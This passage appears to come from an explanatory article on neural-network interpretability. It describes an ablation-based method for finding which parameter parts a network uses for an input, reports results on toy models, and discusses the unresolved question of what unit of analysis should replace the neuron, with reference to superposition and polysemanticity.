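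The method uses ablation to decide which parts an input needs. A small additional network gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 for that input. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0.2 may lose up to 80% of its strength. Training rewards low importance but also requires the weakened network to give the same output as the original.

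This method deals with the redundancy that could hide a unit's importance in the 2018 experiments. If two parts carried the same information and both had an importance of 0, the method would sometimes weaken both severely at once, and the output would change. Training should therefore raise the importance of at least one of them. The 2018 experiments used ablation to test units the researchers had already chosen, whereas this method uses it to help determine what the units are.

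Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the mechanisms of small networks where these were already known, including a toy model of superposition. Jonas and Kording had recommended this kind of check after their experiments on the microprocessor. The method still has to work on much larger networks. It also needs a way to group parts of the same mechanism that lie in different layers, which was easy in the toy models because the researchers already knew which parts belonged together.

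Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the neuron as the unit of analysis. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as directions but still describe polysemanticity as a major challenge, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a pervasive challenge in the most advanced models. The right unit may also differ between features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that superposition requires features to be sparse and the network to tolerate some interference. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, while features that are often present, or for which mistakes do more harm, may need directions with less interference.
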